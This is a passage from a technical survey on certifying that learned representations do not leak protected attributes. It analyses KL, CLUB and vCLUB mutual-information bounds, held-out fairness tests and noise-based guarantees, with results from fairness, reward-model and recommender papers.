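Moyer and colleagues attacked their representations with networks that they trained afterwards, with between zero and three hidden layers. They compared their method with the Variational Fair Autoencoder, which penalises differences between the groups' average features, and with an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues. On Adult, the results were:

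| Method | Income accuracy | Accuracy of a new probe for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 84.2% | 77.6% |

Their method leaked the least at all four network sizes. But 77.6% accuracy is still ten points above guessing, so by Fano's inequality at least 0.10 nats must have remained. If H(X|Y) had been available, a certificate would have shown the problem without an attack. On German, a set of 1,000 credit records with age as the concept, the new probes did no better than guessing against either Moyer and colleagues' method or the Variational Fair Autoencoder, but this is weak evidence because there are so few records.

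In a broader comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier to predict income from each method's representations and plotted accuracy against the demographic parity gap. Each score below is the share of the attainable region that a method covers, so higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

| Method, on Adult | Logistic regression | Random forest | Network with two hidden layers |
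|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.303 | 0.246 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.221 | 0.231 | 0.189 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.105 |
| LAFTR | 0.235 | 0.089 | 0.105 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.122 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.070 |

LAFTR, which trains against an adversary, scores better than two of the KL methods when the customer uses logistic regression, but loses more than half its score against a random forest. The contrastive method's score hardly changes against the forest but drops by a fifth against the deeper network, where Moyer and colleagues' method loses almost half. Training on an upper bound therefore makes a representation safe against every classifier only if the bound ends up small. On Heritage Health, which has records of about 51,000 patients and nine age groups as the concept, the contrastive method again came first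 with all five classifiers.

Gupta and colleagues also investigated why MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting performed so badly. A network with the same architecture as the training adversary could not predict sex from the raw vectors, but it could do so easily after the team rescaled each coordinate to a common mean and spread. Building a similar rescaling step into the adversary during training made little difference. Both methods use deterministic encoders, which can encode a concept at a scale too small for the adversary to learn from. Adding noise of a known size would destroy a signal that small.

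### A held-out test of the KL bound

None of these experiments ends with a certificate, since a bound on the training data can be too low for new people. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, add the missing statistical step. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap ε and a failure probability δ. The method, called FRG, then works as follows:

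1. It splits the data in two and trains a VAE on one part, aiming for a representation that will pass the test.
2. On the other part, it computes the KL divergence for each person, takes the average, and adds a margin so that the result exceeds the true C₁ with probability 1 − δ.
3. If the result is at most ψ(ε), the method releases the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The function ψ comes from Gupta and colleagues' theorem that a parity gap of ε requires at least ψ(ε) nats of mutual information. The method can be tested only once, because repeated tests on the same held-out data would eventually let a leaky representation pass by luck.

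The method guarantees that it releases an unfair representation with probability at most δ, and returning nothing counts as fair. If every candidate were unfair and one in ten passed by chance, the guarantee would hold for δ = 0.1 even though every released representation was unfair.

The margin can come from Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test. Hoeffding's inequality needs a known maximum for the divergence, which an ordinary VAE doesn't have. Luo and colleagues used the t-test, which assumes that the sample average roughly follows a normal distribution. Rare, very large divergences can break this assumption, so the stated confidence in these experiments is approximate.

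In an appendix, Luo and colleagues explain why they chose C₁ over the other published bounds. C₂ can be too low if the adversary is weak, and Moyer and colleagues' bound contains the unknown entropy. They reject the contrastive bound because in their tests it overestimated I(X;Z|Y), which made the limit on leakage too low. They attribute the overestimate to using one dataset for both the true pairs and the comparisons, which makes the terms dependent.

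This objection applies to the estimate and does not affect Gupta and colleagues' inequality. A batch can supply its own comparisons as long as they include the true pair, and separate batches of fresh data give independent estimates. Luo and colleagues' version of the formula draws the comparisons separately. If their calculation left out the true pair, that alone could explain the overestimates, for the same reason that the leave-one-out formula gives an upper bound.

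C₁ is a valid bound, but it is loose, which makes the test very strict. For Adult with ε = 0.2, the threshold ψ(ε) is 0.0044 nats. Since C₁ also limits the information Z carries about the rest of the input, no classifier using a Z that passes the test could predict any balanced yes-or-no property of the input with more than 55% accuracy. In the experiment, FRG returned a representation in every trial and the parity gap stayed near zero, but income predictions were poor, consistent with this limit.

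Part of this strictness is avoidable, because ψ includes an unnecessary factor of two from Gupta and colleagues' theorem. The inequality I ≥ 2π(1 − π)·TV² gives a threshold of 0.0177 nats for the same gap, four times as high. Luo and colleagues also considered using TV directly but wrote that they knew of no function relating it to demographic parity. For two groups, however, the largest parity gap any classifier can produce equals the TV between their representations.

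To get useful representations, Luo and colleagues raised the threshold. They trained models with Song and colleagues' method and chose a limit from the values of C₁ that gave an acceptable measured parity gap. For a gap of 0.08 on Adult, the limit was 0.32 nats, about 450 times ψ(0.08). With that limit, FRG kept the gap below 0.08 in at least 90% of trials on the tasks they tested, with accuracy similar to that of other methods. They state that the formal guarantee no longer holds. Leakage of 0.32 nats would be compatible with a gap of 0.78 for some other classifier.

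### Replacing the bound with an adversary

In 2025 the method changed fundamentally. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, judged the mutual-information version too loose to be practical and replaced the bound with a trained adversary. They first prove that for a binary concept and a binary prediction Ŷ,

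parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ,Y)| / Var(Y).

The worst classifier is the one whose predictions have the largest covariance with the concept. The method trains an adversary to predict Y from Z on the first part of the data, then freezes it. On the held-out part, it pairs people from the two groups, averages the difference in the adversary's predictions, and computes a confidence interval. The representation passes if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

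The proof assumes that the adversary is optimal, meaning that no other function of Z produces a larger gap. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the assumptions of independent samples and normality for the t-test. If the adversary is not optimal, the test certifies only the gap of one frozen probe. No test on samples can confirm optimality for a continuous representation, since confirming it would amount to a distribution-free upper bound on TV.

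Even the most accurate adversary may underestimate the parity gap. Suppose a third of the people are women, and Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men. The TV is 0.2. But only 43% of people with Z = 1 are women, so the most accurate rule predicts "man" for everyone and has a parity gap of zero. If the test compared the predicted probabilities instead, the gap would be 0.036. Either version of the test would pass this representation at ε = 0.08. An adversary trained to maximise the covariance, following the theorem, would find the full gap of 0.2, but in practice Luo and colleagues train the adversary to predict the concept and report that this is sufficient.

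The choice of a t-test over Hoeffding's inequality also matters here. They tried Hoeffding's inequality and found it too conservative. On Adult, the held-out part contains about 2,500 people, enough for roughly 800 pairs. With that many pairs, the inequality would add 0.086 to the measured gap at the confidence level they used, which is more than either of the two smallest thresholds in their experiments, 0.04 and 0.08.

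The experiments used Adult, Heritage Health with sex as the concept, and income records of 195,000 Californians with marital status as the concept. Each method was trained 20 times per threshold, with an allowed failure rate of 10%. FRG kept the gap within the threshold in at least 90% of trials, including when new classifiers were trained to predict the concept itself, and returned a representation at least 90% of the time.

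Most of the six competing methods failed more often, especially at small thresholds and against classifiers trained to predict the concept. The methods of Song et al. and Gupta et al. met the limits on validation data but exceeded them on test data. Moyer et al.'s method stayed within the limits on Adult and Heritage Health, but its predictions were less accurate than FRG's. FARE, which restricts Z to finitely many values, also stayed within the limits.

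These results show that a held-out test prevents many failures caused by overfitting. They are weaker evidence for the claim about every possible classifier, because the final attacks were also trained networks and could miss the same information the adversary missed.

Replacing the KL bound did not remove the conflict between fairness and usefulness either. In one experiment on Adult, Luo and colleagues required a gap of at most 0.035 with 99% confidence. During training, their method widens its confidence interval by a chosen factor to make a pass more likely. No representation passed with factors up to 1.5, and all of them passed with factors of 2 or 2.25 and above. At a factor of 2, income predictions ranked a high earner above a low earner 59% of the time. From 2.25 upwards, that figure fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

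## The contrastive log-ratio upper bound and when it fails

The bounds in the last two sections need a density that the encoder's designer chose, but a frozen network provides only samples. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) proposes the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which is valid when the conditional density is known, and a second version, vCLUB, which learns the density from samples. Papers that say they minimise an upper bound on leakage often use vCLUB, which is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

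### Real pairs and shuffled pairs

Suppose we know the density p(z|y) of the representations in each class. CLUB is the average log-density of real pairs minus that of shuffled pairs:

CLUB = E[log p(Z|Y)] − E′[log p(Z|Y)].

Here E averages over real pairs, and E′ over pairs that combine one person's representation with another person's label. If Z is independent of Y, shuffling the labels doesn't change the distribution of pairs, so CLUB is zero.

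To prove that CLUB is an upper bound, subtract the mutual information, which is E[log p(Z|Y) − log p(Z)]. This leaves

CLUB − I(Y;Z) = E[log p(Z)] − E′[log p(Z|Y)].

At any point z, the pooled density p(z) is the average of p(z|y) over the classes. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so Σ p(y) log p(z|y) ≤ log p(z). The difference is therefore never negative. Cheng and colleagues add that it is zero only when Y and Z are independent.

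The difference is itself a KL divergence:

CLUB = I(Y;Z) + KL( p(y)p(z) ‖ p(y,z) ).

The mutual information is the divergence from the joint distribution to the product of the marginals, and CLUB adds the divergence in the opposite direction. We can also group the shuffled pairs by the two classes involved, which gives

CLUB = Σ p(y)p(y′) KL( p(z|y) ‖ p(z|y′) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. So CLUB is the average divergence between the classes of two randomly chosen people. This formula has already appeared twice. Moyer and colleagues' pairwise penalty is the same average with inputs in place of classes, and for a balanced binary concept the KL sum that trains Fair Normalizing Flows is four times CLUB.

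In the Gaussian example, CLUB is 1 nat, because two random people belong to different classes half the time and the KL divergence between those classes is 2 nats. The bound is valid but useless here, because no representation can leak more than 0.693 nats.

CLUB becomes more informative as the leak shrinks. With means of +0.1 and −0.1, CLUB is 0.010 nats, and the true mutual information is about 0.005. CLUB is typically about twice the mutual information for weak leaks, because the two KL divergences are almost equal. This overestimate does not loosen the limit on probe accuracy, because for a balanced binary concept CLUB is at least TV², twice the lower bound that Pinsker's inequality gives for the mutual information. A CLUB of 0.010 therefore limits TV to 0.1 and accuracy to 55%. The best probe in this example scores 54.0%.

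A bigger problem arises when the representations fully reveal the classes of a few people. If some representation can occur in one class but never in another, the divergence between these classes is infinite, and so is CLUB. The scheme that reveals the class of a random 14% of people leaks only 0.097 nats, but its CLUB is infinite, and would be even if it revealed the class of only one person in a million.

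To estimate CLUB from N pairs, Cheng and colleagues compare each representation with all N labels in the batch. One of those labels is the representation's own, so the estimate is too low by a fraction 1/N on average, although they call it unbiased. Excluding that label from the comparison removes the bias.

Even with this correction, CLUB is of little use to a certifier who knows the density. Someone who knows p(z|y) for every class can estimate the mutual information directly, and someone who knows only p(z|x) gets a bound on all the information Z contains about the input. CLUB is mainly useful in training. Because it is an average of log-densities, using a single randomly shuffled pair per example gives the same expected value with much less computation. The leave-one-out bound lacks this property because it takes the logarithm of a sum.

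### Replacing the density with a learned one

vCLUB replaces the true conditional density with a variational distribution q, usually a neural network. In erasure work q generally predicts the concept from the representation:

vCLUB = E[log q(Y|Z)] − E′[log q(Y|Z)].

Cheng and colleagues train an encoder with it by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a batch of pairs from the current encoder.
2. Update q to give the real pairs a higher likelihood.
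3. Compute vCLUB on the batch, using either all the shuffled pairs or one random pair per example.
4. Update the encoder to lower vCLUB.

Each change to the encoder also changes the true conditional distribution, so q has to keep catching up.

To see when vCLUB is an upper bound, write the mutual information as E[log p(Y|Z)] − E[log p(Y)] and subtract it:

vCLUB − I(Y;Z) = E′[ log( p(Y)/q(Y|Z) ) ] − E[ log( p(Y|Z)/q(Y|Z) ) ].

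With q(y,z) = q(y|z)p(z), the joint distribution that q implies, both terms are KL divergences:

vCLUB − I(Y;Z) = KL( p(y)p(z) ‖ q(y,z) ) − KL( p(y,z) ‖ q(y,z) ).

vCLUB is an upper bound exactly when q is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to the distribution under independence. If q has not captured the remaining dependence between the representation and the concept, it resembles the distribution under independence, and the bound fails. Cheng and colleagues derive the identity behind this condition and state that vCLUB "no longer guarantees" an upper bound.

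### A probe's lower bound plus a correction

When the concept is discrete, q(y|z) is a probe. The last term in the identity is then the gap between the probe's lower bound and the true mutual information, so

vCLUB = [ H(Y) − CE(q) ] + E[ KL( p(y) ‖ q(·|Z) ) ].

The square brackets contain the ordinary lower bound from a probe. The other term measures how far the probe's predictions differ from the overall class proportions. We can compute it from those proportions and unlabelled vectors, so it contains no information about any dependence that the probe missed. vCLUB adds this term to the lower bound, and the sum is not guaranteed to reach the true mutual information.

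For a binary concept coded as +1 and −1, the formula is even simpler. Let f(z) be the probe's logit, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities for the two classes. Then log q(y|z) equals y·f(z)/2 minus a term that does not depend on y. That term cancels between real and shuffled pairs, leaving

vCLUB = ½·Cov(Y, f(Z)).

In the XOR example, Y is the product of two random signs and has zero covariance with any linear function of them. Every linear q therefore gives a vCLUB of zero, even though the representation leaks 0.693 nats. Predicting Z from Y instead may not help. If q models Z given Y as a Gaussian with independent coordinates, as in Cheng and colleagues' implementation, the best fit for both classes has mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. Real and shuffled pairs then get the same score, and vCLUB is again zero.

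The covariance formula also shows that vCLUB depends on how confident q is. Doubling every logit doubles vCLUB but leaves the mutual information unchanged. Take the probe from the Gaussian example that uses only the sign of Z and is right 84% of the time:

| Probability that q gives its guess | Probe's lower bound, in nats | vCLUB, in nats | True value, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.337 |
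| 84% | 0.256 | 0.569 | 0.337 |
| 99.9% | −0.40 | 2.36 | 0.337 |

The guesses are the same in all three rows, but an underconfident q gives a value below the true leakage, and an overconfident q gives one more than three times the largest possible leakage.

Calibrating the probe does not solve the problem. A probe is calibrated if, for example, the guesses it makes with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time. For such a probe, vCLUB equals the true CLUB between the concept and the probe's output, so it is an upper bound on the information in that output, but the representation may contain much more. On XOR, a probe that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated, but its output contains no information about the concept.

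If the variables are independent, vCLUB is exactly zero for any fixed q. A vCLUB clearly different from zero on fresh data is therefore evidence of a leak, but a value near zero does not rule one out. The lookup argument makes this unavoidable, because a q trained on samples learns nothing about the cells missing from them, so its vCLUB on fresh data is close to zero.

### The error term is the quantity we are looking for

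Cheng and colleagues do give a guarantee for vCLUB. If the average KL divergence from the true conditional distribution to q is at most ε, then vCLUB is either an upper bound or within ε of the mutual information. In both cases

I(Y;Z) ≤ vCLUB + ε.

This follows from the identity, because subtracting a KL divergence of at most ε from a non-negative number gives at least −ε. To use the guarantee, a certifier needs a value for ε. When q is a probe, the divergence is the gap CE(q) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y|Z) is the unknown part of the mutual information. A proof that ε is small therefore already gives an upper bound on the leakage without CLUB.

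The bound H(Y) − CE(q) + ε is Song and colleagues' C₂ + ℓ. It is smaller than vCLUB + ε by the correction term, so once ε is known, using CLUB only loosens the certificate.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a large enough network and enough data make ε small. They assume that the true conditional distribution is Gaussian with a known variance, and bound ε by a constant times the expected length of a vector that includes the random noise in the data. This length stays above zero even when q fits perfectly, so the argument as written does not show that ε vanishes. A corrected version would still apply only in the limit of infinite data, so it would not give a value of ε for 10,000 samples.

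### An encoder that misleads q

The errors in q so far have been accidental, but training also pushes the encoder toward outputs that q gets wrong. Suppose the encoder outputs Z = Y + N and q has learned the correct logit, 2z. vCLUB is then 1 nat. If the encoder switches to −Y + N while q stays fixed, vCLUB drops to −1, but the leakage is still 0.337 nats. If it outputs −10Y + N, vCLUB falls to −10, even though Z now reveals the concept almost perfectly. With q fixed, gradient descent on vCLUB would favor this change, although it doubles the leakage.

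A negative vCLUB is a useful warning, since mutual information is never negative. Refitting q would also expose the flipped sign immediately. The algorithm therefore alternates between training q and training the encoder, but this works only if q can learn faster than the encoder changes and can represent the new relationship. A linear q cannot represent the relationship produced by the encoder that turned a direct leak (Y, S) into the XOR pair (Y·S, S), so vCLUB stays at zero no matter how long q trains.

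A misled q could also explain why the word vectors that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained with CLUB still revealed gender.

### What the original experiments tested

Cheng and colleagues first tested vCLUB on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors with known mutual information of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 nats. For each value, they trained each estimator on 4,000 batches of 64 pairs. In a second test, they passed one vector in each pair through an invertible cubic transformation, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. vCLUB mostly overestimated the true values, while MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE mostly underestimated them. vCLUB also had the lowest bias and the lowest error when bias and variance were combined.

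The exact CLUB is far above the true mutual information in the Gaussian test. For vectors with correlation ρ in each coordinate, the mutual information is −10·log(1 − ρ²) and CLUB is 20ρ²/(1 − ρ²). When the true value is 2 nats, CLUB is 4.4, and when the true value is 10 nats, CLUB is 34.4.

The reported estimates must have been much closer than that when the true value was 10 nats. With batches of 64, InfoNCE cannot exceed log 64, or 4.2 nats, so a trained InfoNCE critic underestimates 10 nats by 5.8 to 10 nats. If vCLUB had a smaller bias there, as the overall ranking suggests, its estimate was below 20 nats. The learned q was therefore a poor approximation of the true density, and its error cancelled much of CLUB's overestimate. One likely reason is that q had a single hidden layer of 15 units, too few to represent the 20-dimensional linear relationship in the data. A better q would have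 moved the estimate towards 34.4 nats and made it less accurate.

None of these tests covers the range that matters for erasure. The smallest true mutual information they use, 2 nats, is almost three times the entropy of a balanced binary concept, while a useful certificate has to distinguish 0.01 nats from 0.1.

Two further experiments used the estimators as training penalties. The first was an information bottleneck, which trains an encoder to keep what it needs to classify handwritten digits and discard everything else about the image. The second was domain adaptation, in which a classifier learns from labelled images of one kind and must then classify unlabelled images of another kind. In domain adaptation, the penalty separates a vector describing an image's content from one describing its style. The table shows one of six domain adaptation tasks, moving from plain digits to digits on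 coloured backgrounds.

| Training penalty | Errors on digits, information bottleneck | Accuracy on the new kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| NWJ | 1.29% | 83.3% |
| MINE | 1.17% | 88.4% |
| InfoNCE | 1.24% | 85.5% |
| Rate with a standard Gaussian prior | 1.13% | 76.4% |
| Leave-one-out | training failed | 76.2% |
| CLUB with the true density | 1.12% | not available |
| vCLUB | 1.10% | 93.7% |
| vCLUB, one shuffled pair per example | 1.06% | 94.6% |

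In domain adaptation, vCLUB is clearly the best training penalty. The rate and leave-one-out penalties also used a learned density in that task, so none of the upper bounds in the right-hand column was guaranteed to hold. The differences in the bottleneck test are small, since the gap between 1.12% and 1.06% is six of the 10,000 images in the standard test set.

The bottleneck encoder has a known density, so the exact CLUB was available, but vCLUB still did slightly better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that errors in q add noise to training, which helps the network generalise. This is a sensible reason to prefer vCLUB for training, but not for bounding leakage. Both experiments measured performance on the main task, not how much unwanted information remained.

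### Correcting for the error in q

Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, tried to add the missing error to the bound. For any q that gives positive probability wherever the true posterior does, they prove that

I(Y;Z) ≤ E[ −log q(Y) ] + E[ log q(Y|Z) ] + KL( p(y,z) ‖ q(y,z) ),

where q(y) is the average of q(y|z) over all representations. The first term is at least H(Y), and the other two add up to exactly −H(Y|Z). So the bound is valid even for a terrible probe, because the KL term makes up the whole gap.

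They also prove a version that replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence,

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ R^(α−1) ], with R = p(Y|Z)/q(Y|Z).

For α > 1, D_α is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the bound is still valid but looser. A higher α gives more weight to cases where q is badly wrong. Colombo and colleagues used α = 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8.

Both versions contain the ratio R, which depends on the true posterior. Colombo and colleagues estimate R with another network, a critic trained to distinguish real labels from labels drawn from q. If the critic cannot tell them apart, its estimate of R is 1 and the correction disappears. On XOR, a linear q assigns each label a probability of 50%, and a linear critic cannot distinguish the real label, the product of the signs, from a coin toss, so the corrected bound is also zero. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may no longer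 hold once R is estimated, and call the resulting quantities "surrogates".

Training with the correction gave them better control. They used tweets with race as the concept, as Elazar and Goldberg had done, and trained a new classifier to predict race from the finished vectors. With vCLUB, they found only two regimes. At low penalties, the classifier was about 60% accurate and the main task hardly suffered. At higher penalties, its accuracy fell to about 50%, but few features useful for the main task remained. With the corrected losses, they could reach intermediate levels, and on one of the tasks they reduced the classifier to chance with a 5% drop in task accuracy.

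The same split appeared when rewriting restaurant reviews to reverse their sentiment, which requires a representation that keeps a review's content but not its sentiment. At a high penalty, the vCLUB model turned a sentence about soft, flavourful, freshly made food into "i hate it", which has the right sentiment but no longer mentions the food.

The chance-level scores come from only one kind of attacker, a small neural network, while the 60% result proves that at least 0.02 nats of mutual information remained.

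### Claims in papers from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers repeat the caveat about vCLUB and then ignore it, or leave it out.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) applies vCLUB to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and tend to give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. The concept is which of two answers is longer, the representation is the difference between the reward model's internal vectors for them, and q is a two-layer classifier. Pengyu Cheng, the first author of the CLUB paper, is a co-author.

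Li and colleagues state that vCLUB is an upper bound for *any* variational distribution q. They use Jensen's inequality to prove the bound for the true conditional density, then substitute q in the last step and call the result a practical upper bound. But if q ignores Z, vCLUB is zero even when the mutual information is positive.

The reward model's preference for length decreased but did not disappear. On a benchmark of answers, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533 with standard training and 0.468 with the paper's method, the lowest of the methods compared. If reward and length were jointly Gaussian, these correlations would correspond to 0.167 and 0.124 nats. The benchmark result does not directly test the bound, which concerns pairs of training answers, and some of the correlation may be legitimate because longer answers can be better. Even so, the result is far from the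 elimination promised in the title.

The method did much better on formatting. After standard training on data with a few deliberately mislabelled examples, the reward model preferred answers in bold 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time. With the vCLUB penalty, these rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Language models trained with the length-corrected reward also wrote shorter answers, averaging 679 tokens against 754 for the original model. Their average score on nine benchmarks was higher than that of models trained with the other reward models.

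In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) use vCLUB to remove attributes such as gender, age and occupation from the vectors that represent users in a recommender system. They first remove each attribute separately, then find a weighted average of the resulting vectors that protects all of the attributes. They acknowledge that vCLUB is not always an upper bound and restate the condition under which it is one, but do not check whether the condition holds.

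They nevertheless claim a theoretical guarantee that their method removes several attributes at once. According to their theorem, the total leakage after the two steps exceeds the lowest total that a joint optimisation could reach by at most 2kL(C + 2r), where k is the number of attributes, C limits the size of the original vectors, r limits how far the method may move them, and L is the largest rate at which mutual information can change as the vectors move. The theorem also assumes that the first step finds the true minimum of the mutual information, which training with vCLUB does not ensure.

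Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would not limit leakage, because the best joint solution might also leak a lot. Also, no finite L exists for vectors without noise. For example, if all users have the same vector, the leakage is zero, but moving the women's vectors by a millionth of a unit reveals everyone's gender.

The method's measured results are better than its theory. On a dataset of a million film ratings, an attacker predicted gender from the original vectors with a balanced accuracy of between 71% and 76%, depending on the recommender. After erasure, its accuracy was between 47% and 53%. The method reduced a standard measure of recommendation quality by 3.4% on average across all experiments, compared with 30.3% for adversarial training. Each attacker predicted only one attribute, so the tests would not have detected vectors that reveal a combination, such as whether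 a user is an older woman or a younger man.

*Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (Kashyap, Schuller and Pathirana, 2026) used vCLUB to measure how much the features of speech that convey emotion, language and illness have in common. Using vCLUB as a measurement makes the missing guarantee more serious. The paper paired MINE as a lower bound with vCLUB, with a Gaussian q, as an upper bound, and added KSG, a training-free estimator based on distances between neighbouring data points.

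| Pair of feature sets | MINE, in nats | vCLUB, in nats | KSG, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and language | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Emotion and illness | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Language and illness | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Voice source and vocal tract | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Kashyap and colleagues conclude from the vCLUB values that almost perfect separation of the first three feature sets is possible, even in the worst case. But the KSG estimate is above vCLUB, the supposed upper bound, in every row, and is almost four times as high in the second. KSG can also be wrong, particularly with dozens of features, so the comparison doesn't show which estimate is closer to the true value, only that vCLUB cannot serve as the worst case. Kashyap and colleagues also take MINE never exceeding vCLUB as confirmation that the bounds are valid, but their procedure enforces that order.

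The feature sets also share some measurements of voice quality. If a shared measurement comes from the same recording in both sets, each set determines it exactly, so the mutual information between the continuous features is infinite. A q that had learned this relationship would give a large vCLUB.

Some fairness papers penalise mutual information without using CLUB. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) trains a model to detect the eye disease glaucoma from images while hiding attributes such as race and gender. It describes each image by a set of weights, based on the image's similarity to 64 learned vectors, and computes the mutual information between these weights and the attribute in each batch. The calculation amounts to choosing one of the 64 vectors at random according to the weights, which is a form of post-processing. By the data-processing inequality, the exact mutual information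 is therefore a *lower* bound on what the full image vector reveals about the attribute. *FairEnc* uses it as a penalty alongside adversarial training and does not present it as a certificate.

### The case for vCLUB as a training loss

None of this makes vCLUB a bad thing to minimise. A training loss only has to push the encoder in a useful direction, and vCLUB has one advantage over ordinary adversarial training that the formula for a binary concept makes clear. The cross-entropy of a probe with logit f is

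CE(q) = E[ log( 2·cosh(f(Z)/2) ) ] − ½·E[ Y·f(Z) ].

An adversarially trained encoder is trained to maximize this. The first term grows whenever the logits become extreme in either direction, even if Z is already independent of the concept, so the encoder can keep increasing its reward by distorting the representation. vCLUB cancels this term by subtracting the shuffled pairs. When Z is independent of the concept, vCLUB is zero for every q, and making the logits larger does not increase the reward.

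Colombo and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. In their tests on tweets, adversarial training broke down when the weight on the penalty rose above 5, while the methods based on mutual information did not. With five categories of restaurant instead of two classes, adversarial training broke down at a weight of 0.01.

vCLUB is also cheap, since with one shuffled pair per example the cost grows in proportion to the batch size, and it works with deterministic encoders, for which the rate is infinite. A designer can use it to find a representation that seems to leak little, then discard q and certify the result by a method that does not depend on how well q was trained.

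## Adding noise to activations to bound leakage

Adding random noise to the finished vectors is one such method. The encoder can be any network, trained with vCLUB, against a probe or in some other way, because the bounds depend on the noise and on where the clean vectors lie, not on how the network produced them. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the activation vector and, if it is longer than a chosen limit R, shrink it to length R.
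2. Add an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each coordinate.
3. Release only the noisy vector Z and keep the clipped vector S private.

### What clipping and noise guarantee for any network

The information that Z carries about S is a difference of two differential entropies, the version of entropy for continuous variables: I(S;Z) = h(Z) − h(noise). The entropy of the noise is known. The covariance matrix of Z is that of the clipped vectors, Σ, plus σ² in each coordinate. Of all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, so replacing Z with a Gaussian can only raise the result. Together with the data-processing inequality, this gives the channel bound:

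I(Y;Z) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ ½ log det(I + Σ/σ²),

where the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. The right-hand side is the sum of ½ log(1 + λ/σ²) over the principal directions of the vectors, where λ is the variance in each direction. This is the rate bound with the best Gaussian r, so in the Gaussian example it again gives 0.347 nats.

Clipping makes the bound computable without any data. The variances add up to at most R², and log(1 + x) is at most x, so the bound never exceeds R²/(2σ²) in any number of dimensions. Certifying that leakage is at most 0.01 nats this way requires σ = 7.1R. For a 768-dimensional activation, the noise vector is then typically 196 times as long as the longest possible clipped activation.

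That much noise also destroys the useful information in the vector. Two clipped vectors are at most 2R apart, so the TV between any two groups' noisy vectors is at most 2Φ(R/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At σ = 7.1R, no classifier can predict *any* balanced yes-or-no property from the noisy vector with more than 55.6% accuracy.

Designing the noise carefully does not greatly reduce the amount needed. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) proves that Gaussian noise which keeps the information below a small v for every network and every distribution must have a typical length of at least a constant times R√d/√v, where d is the number of dimensions. To use less noise, the certifier has to know something about the actual vectors.

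### A bound based on the distance between classes

After erasure, the classes' distributions of vectors should be close, so noise has to hide only the remaining difference. The 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ measures this difference. W₂² is the smallest average squared distance between paired vectors that we can get by pairing the vectors of one class with those of another.

If two clean vectors s and s′ are partners, their noisy versions follow Gaussians with the same spread, centred at s and s′. The KL divergence between these Gaussians is |s − s′|²/(2σ²). Each class's noisy distribution is a mixture of such Gaussians. Mixing cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence between the two classes is at most the average over partners. With the best matching, this average is W₂²/(2σ²). *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and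 colleagues, 2019) uses the same argument to compare a smoothed sample with a smoothed population.

The exact CLUB is the average KL divergence between the classes of two randomly chosen people, and it is an upper bound on the mutual information. So

I(Y;Z) ≤ Σ p(y)p(y′) W₂²(y,y′)/(2σ²).

For a balanced binary concept, the bound becomes W₂²/(4σ²). Noise also fixes CLUB's worst defect, which is that the divergences can be infinite. They are now finite because each Gaussian covers the whole space.

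With clipping alone, W₂ can be as large as 2R. The bound is then R²/σ², twice the channel bound, so 0.01 nats requires σ = 10R. If erasure has brought W₂ down to 0.1R, σ = 0.5R gives the same 0.01 nats. At that noise level, the channel bound allows almost 2 nats about everything else in a high-dimensional vector. For example, a balanced task label stored at opposite ends of the ball would still be readable with 97.7% accuracy.

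Gitiaux and Rangwala describe the roles of training and noise in similar terms. Differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change the output's distribution, relies entirely on noise to hide information. Their method relies mostly on training, and uses noise to ensure that what holds for the sample also holds for the population.

The distance bound also detects the XOR leak that every linear probe misses. Matching the two classes means flipping one sign in each pair, a move of length 2, so the bound is 1/σ², or 0.01 nats at σ = 10. The true leak is only about 0.00005 nats, because recovering the product of the two signs requires reading both through the noise.

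### Certifying that the classes are close

A certifier still has to show that W₂ is small, which the lookup argument does not rule out. If the cells are tiny and each is labelled by coin toss, almost every vector has a near neighbour in the other class, so W₂ is small even though the clean vector determines the label.

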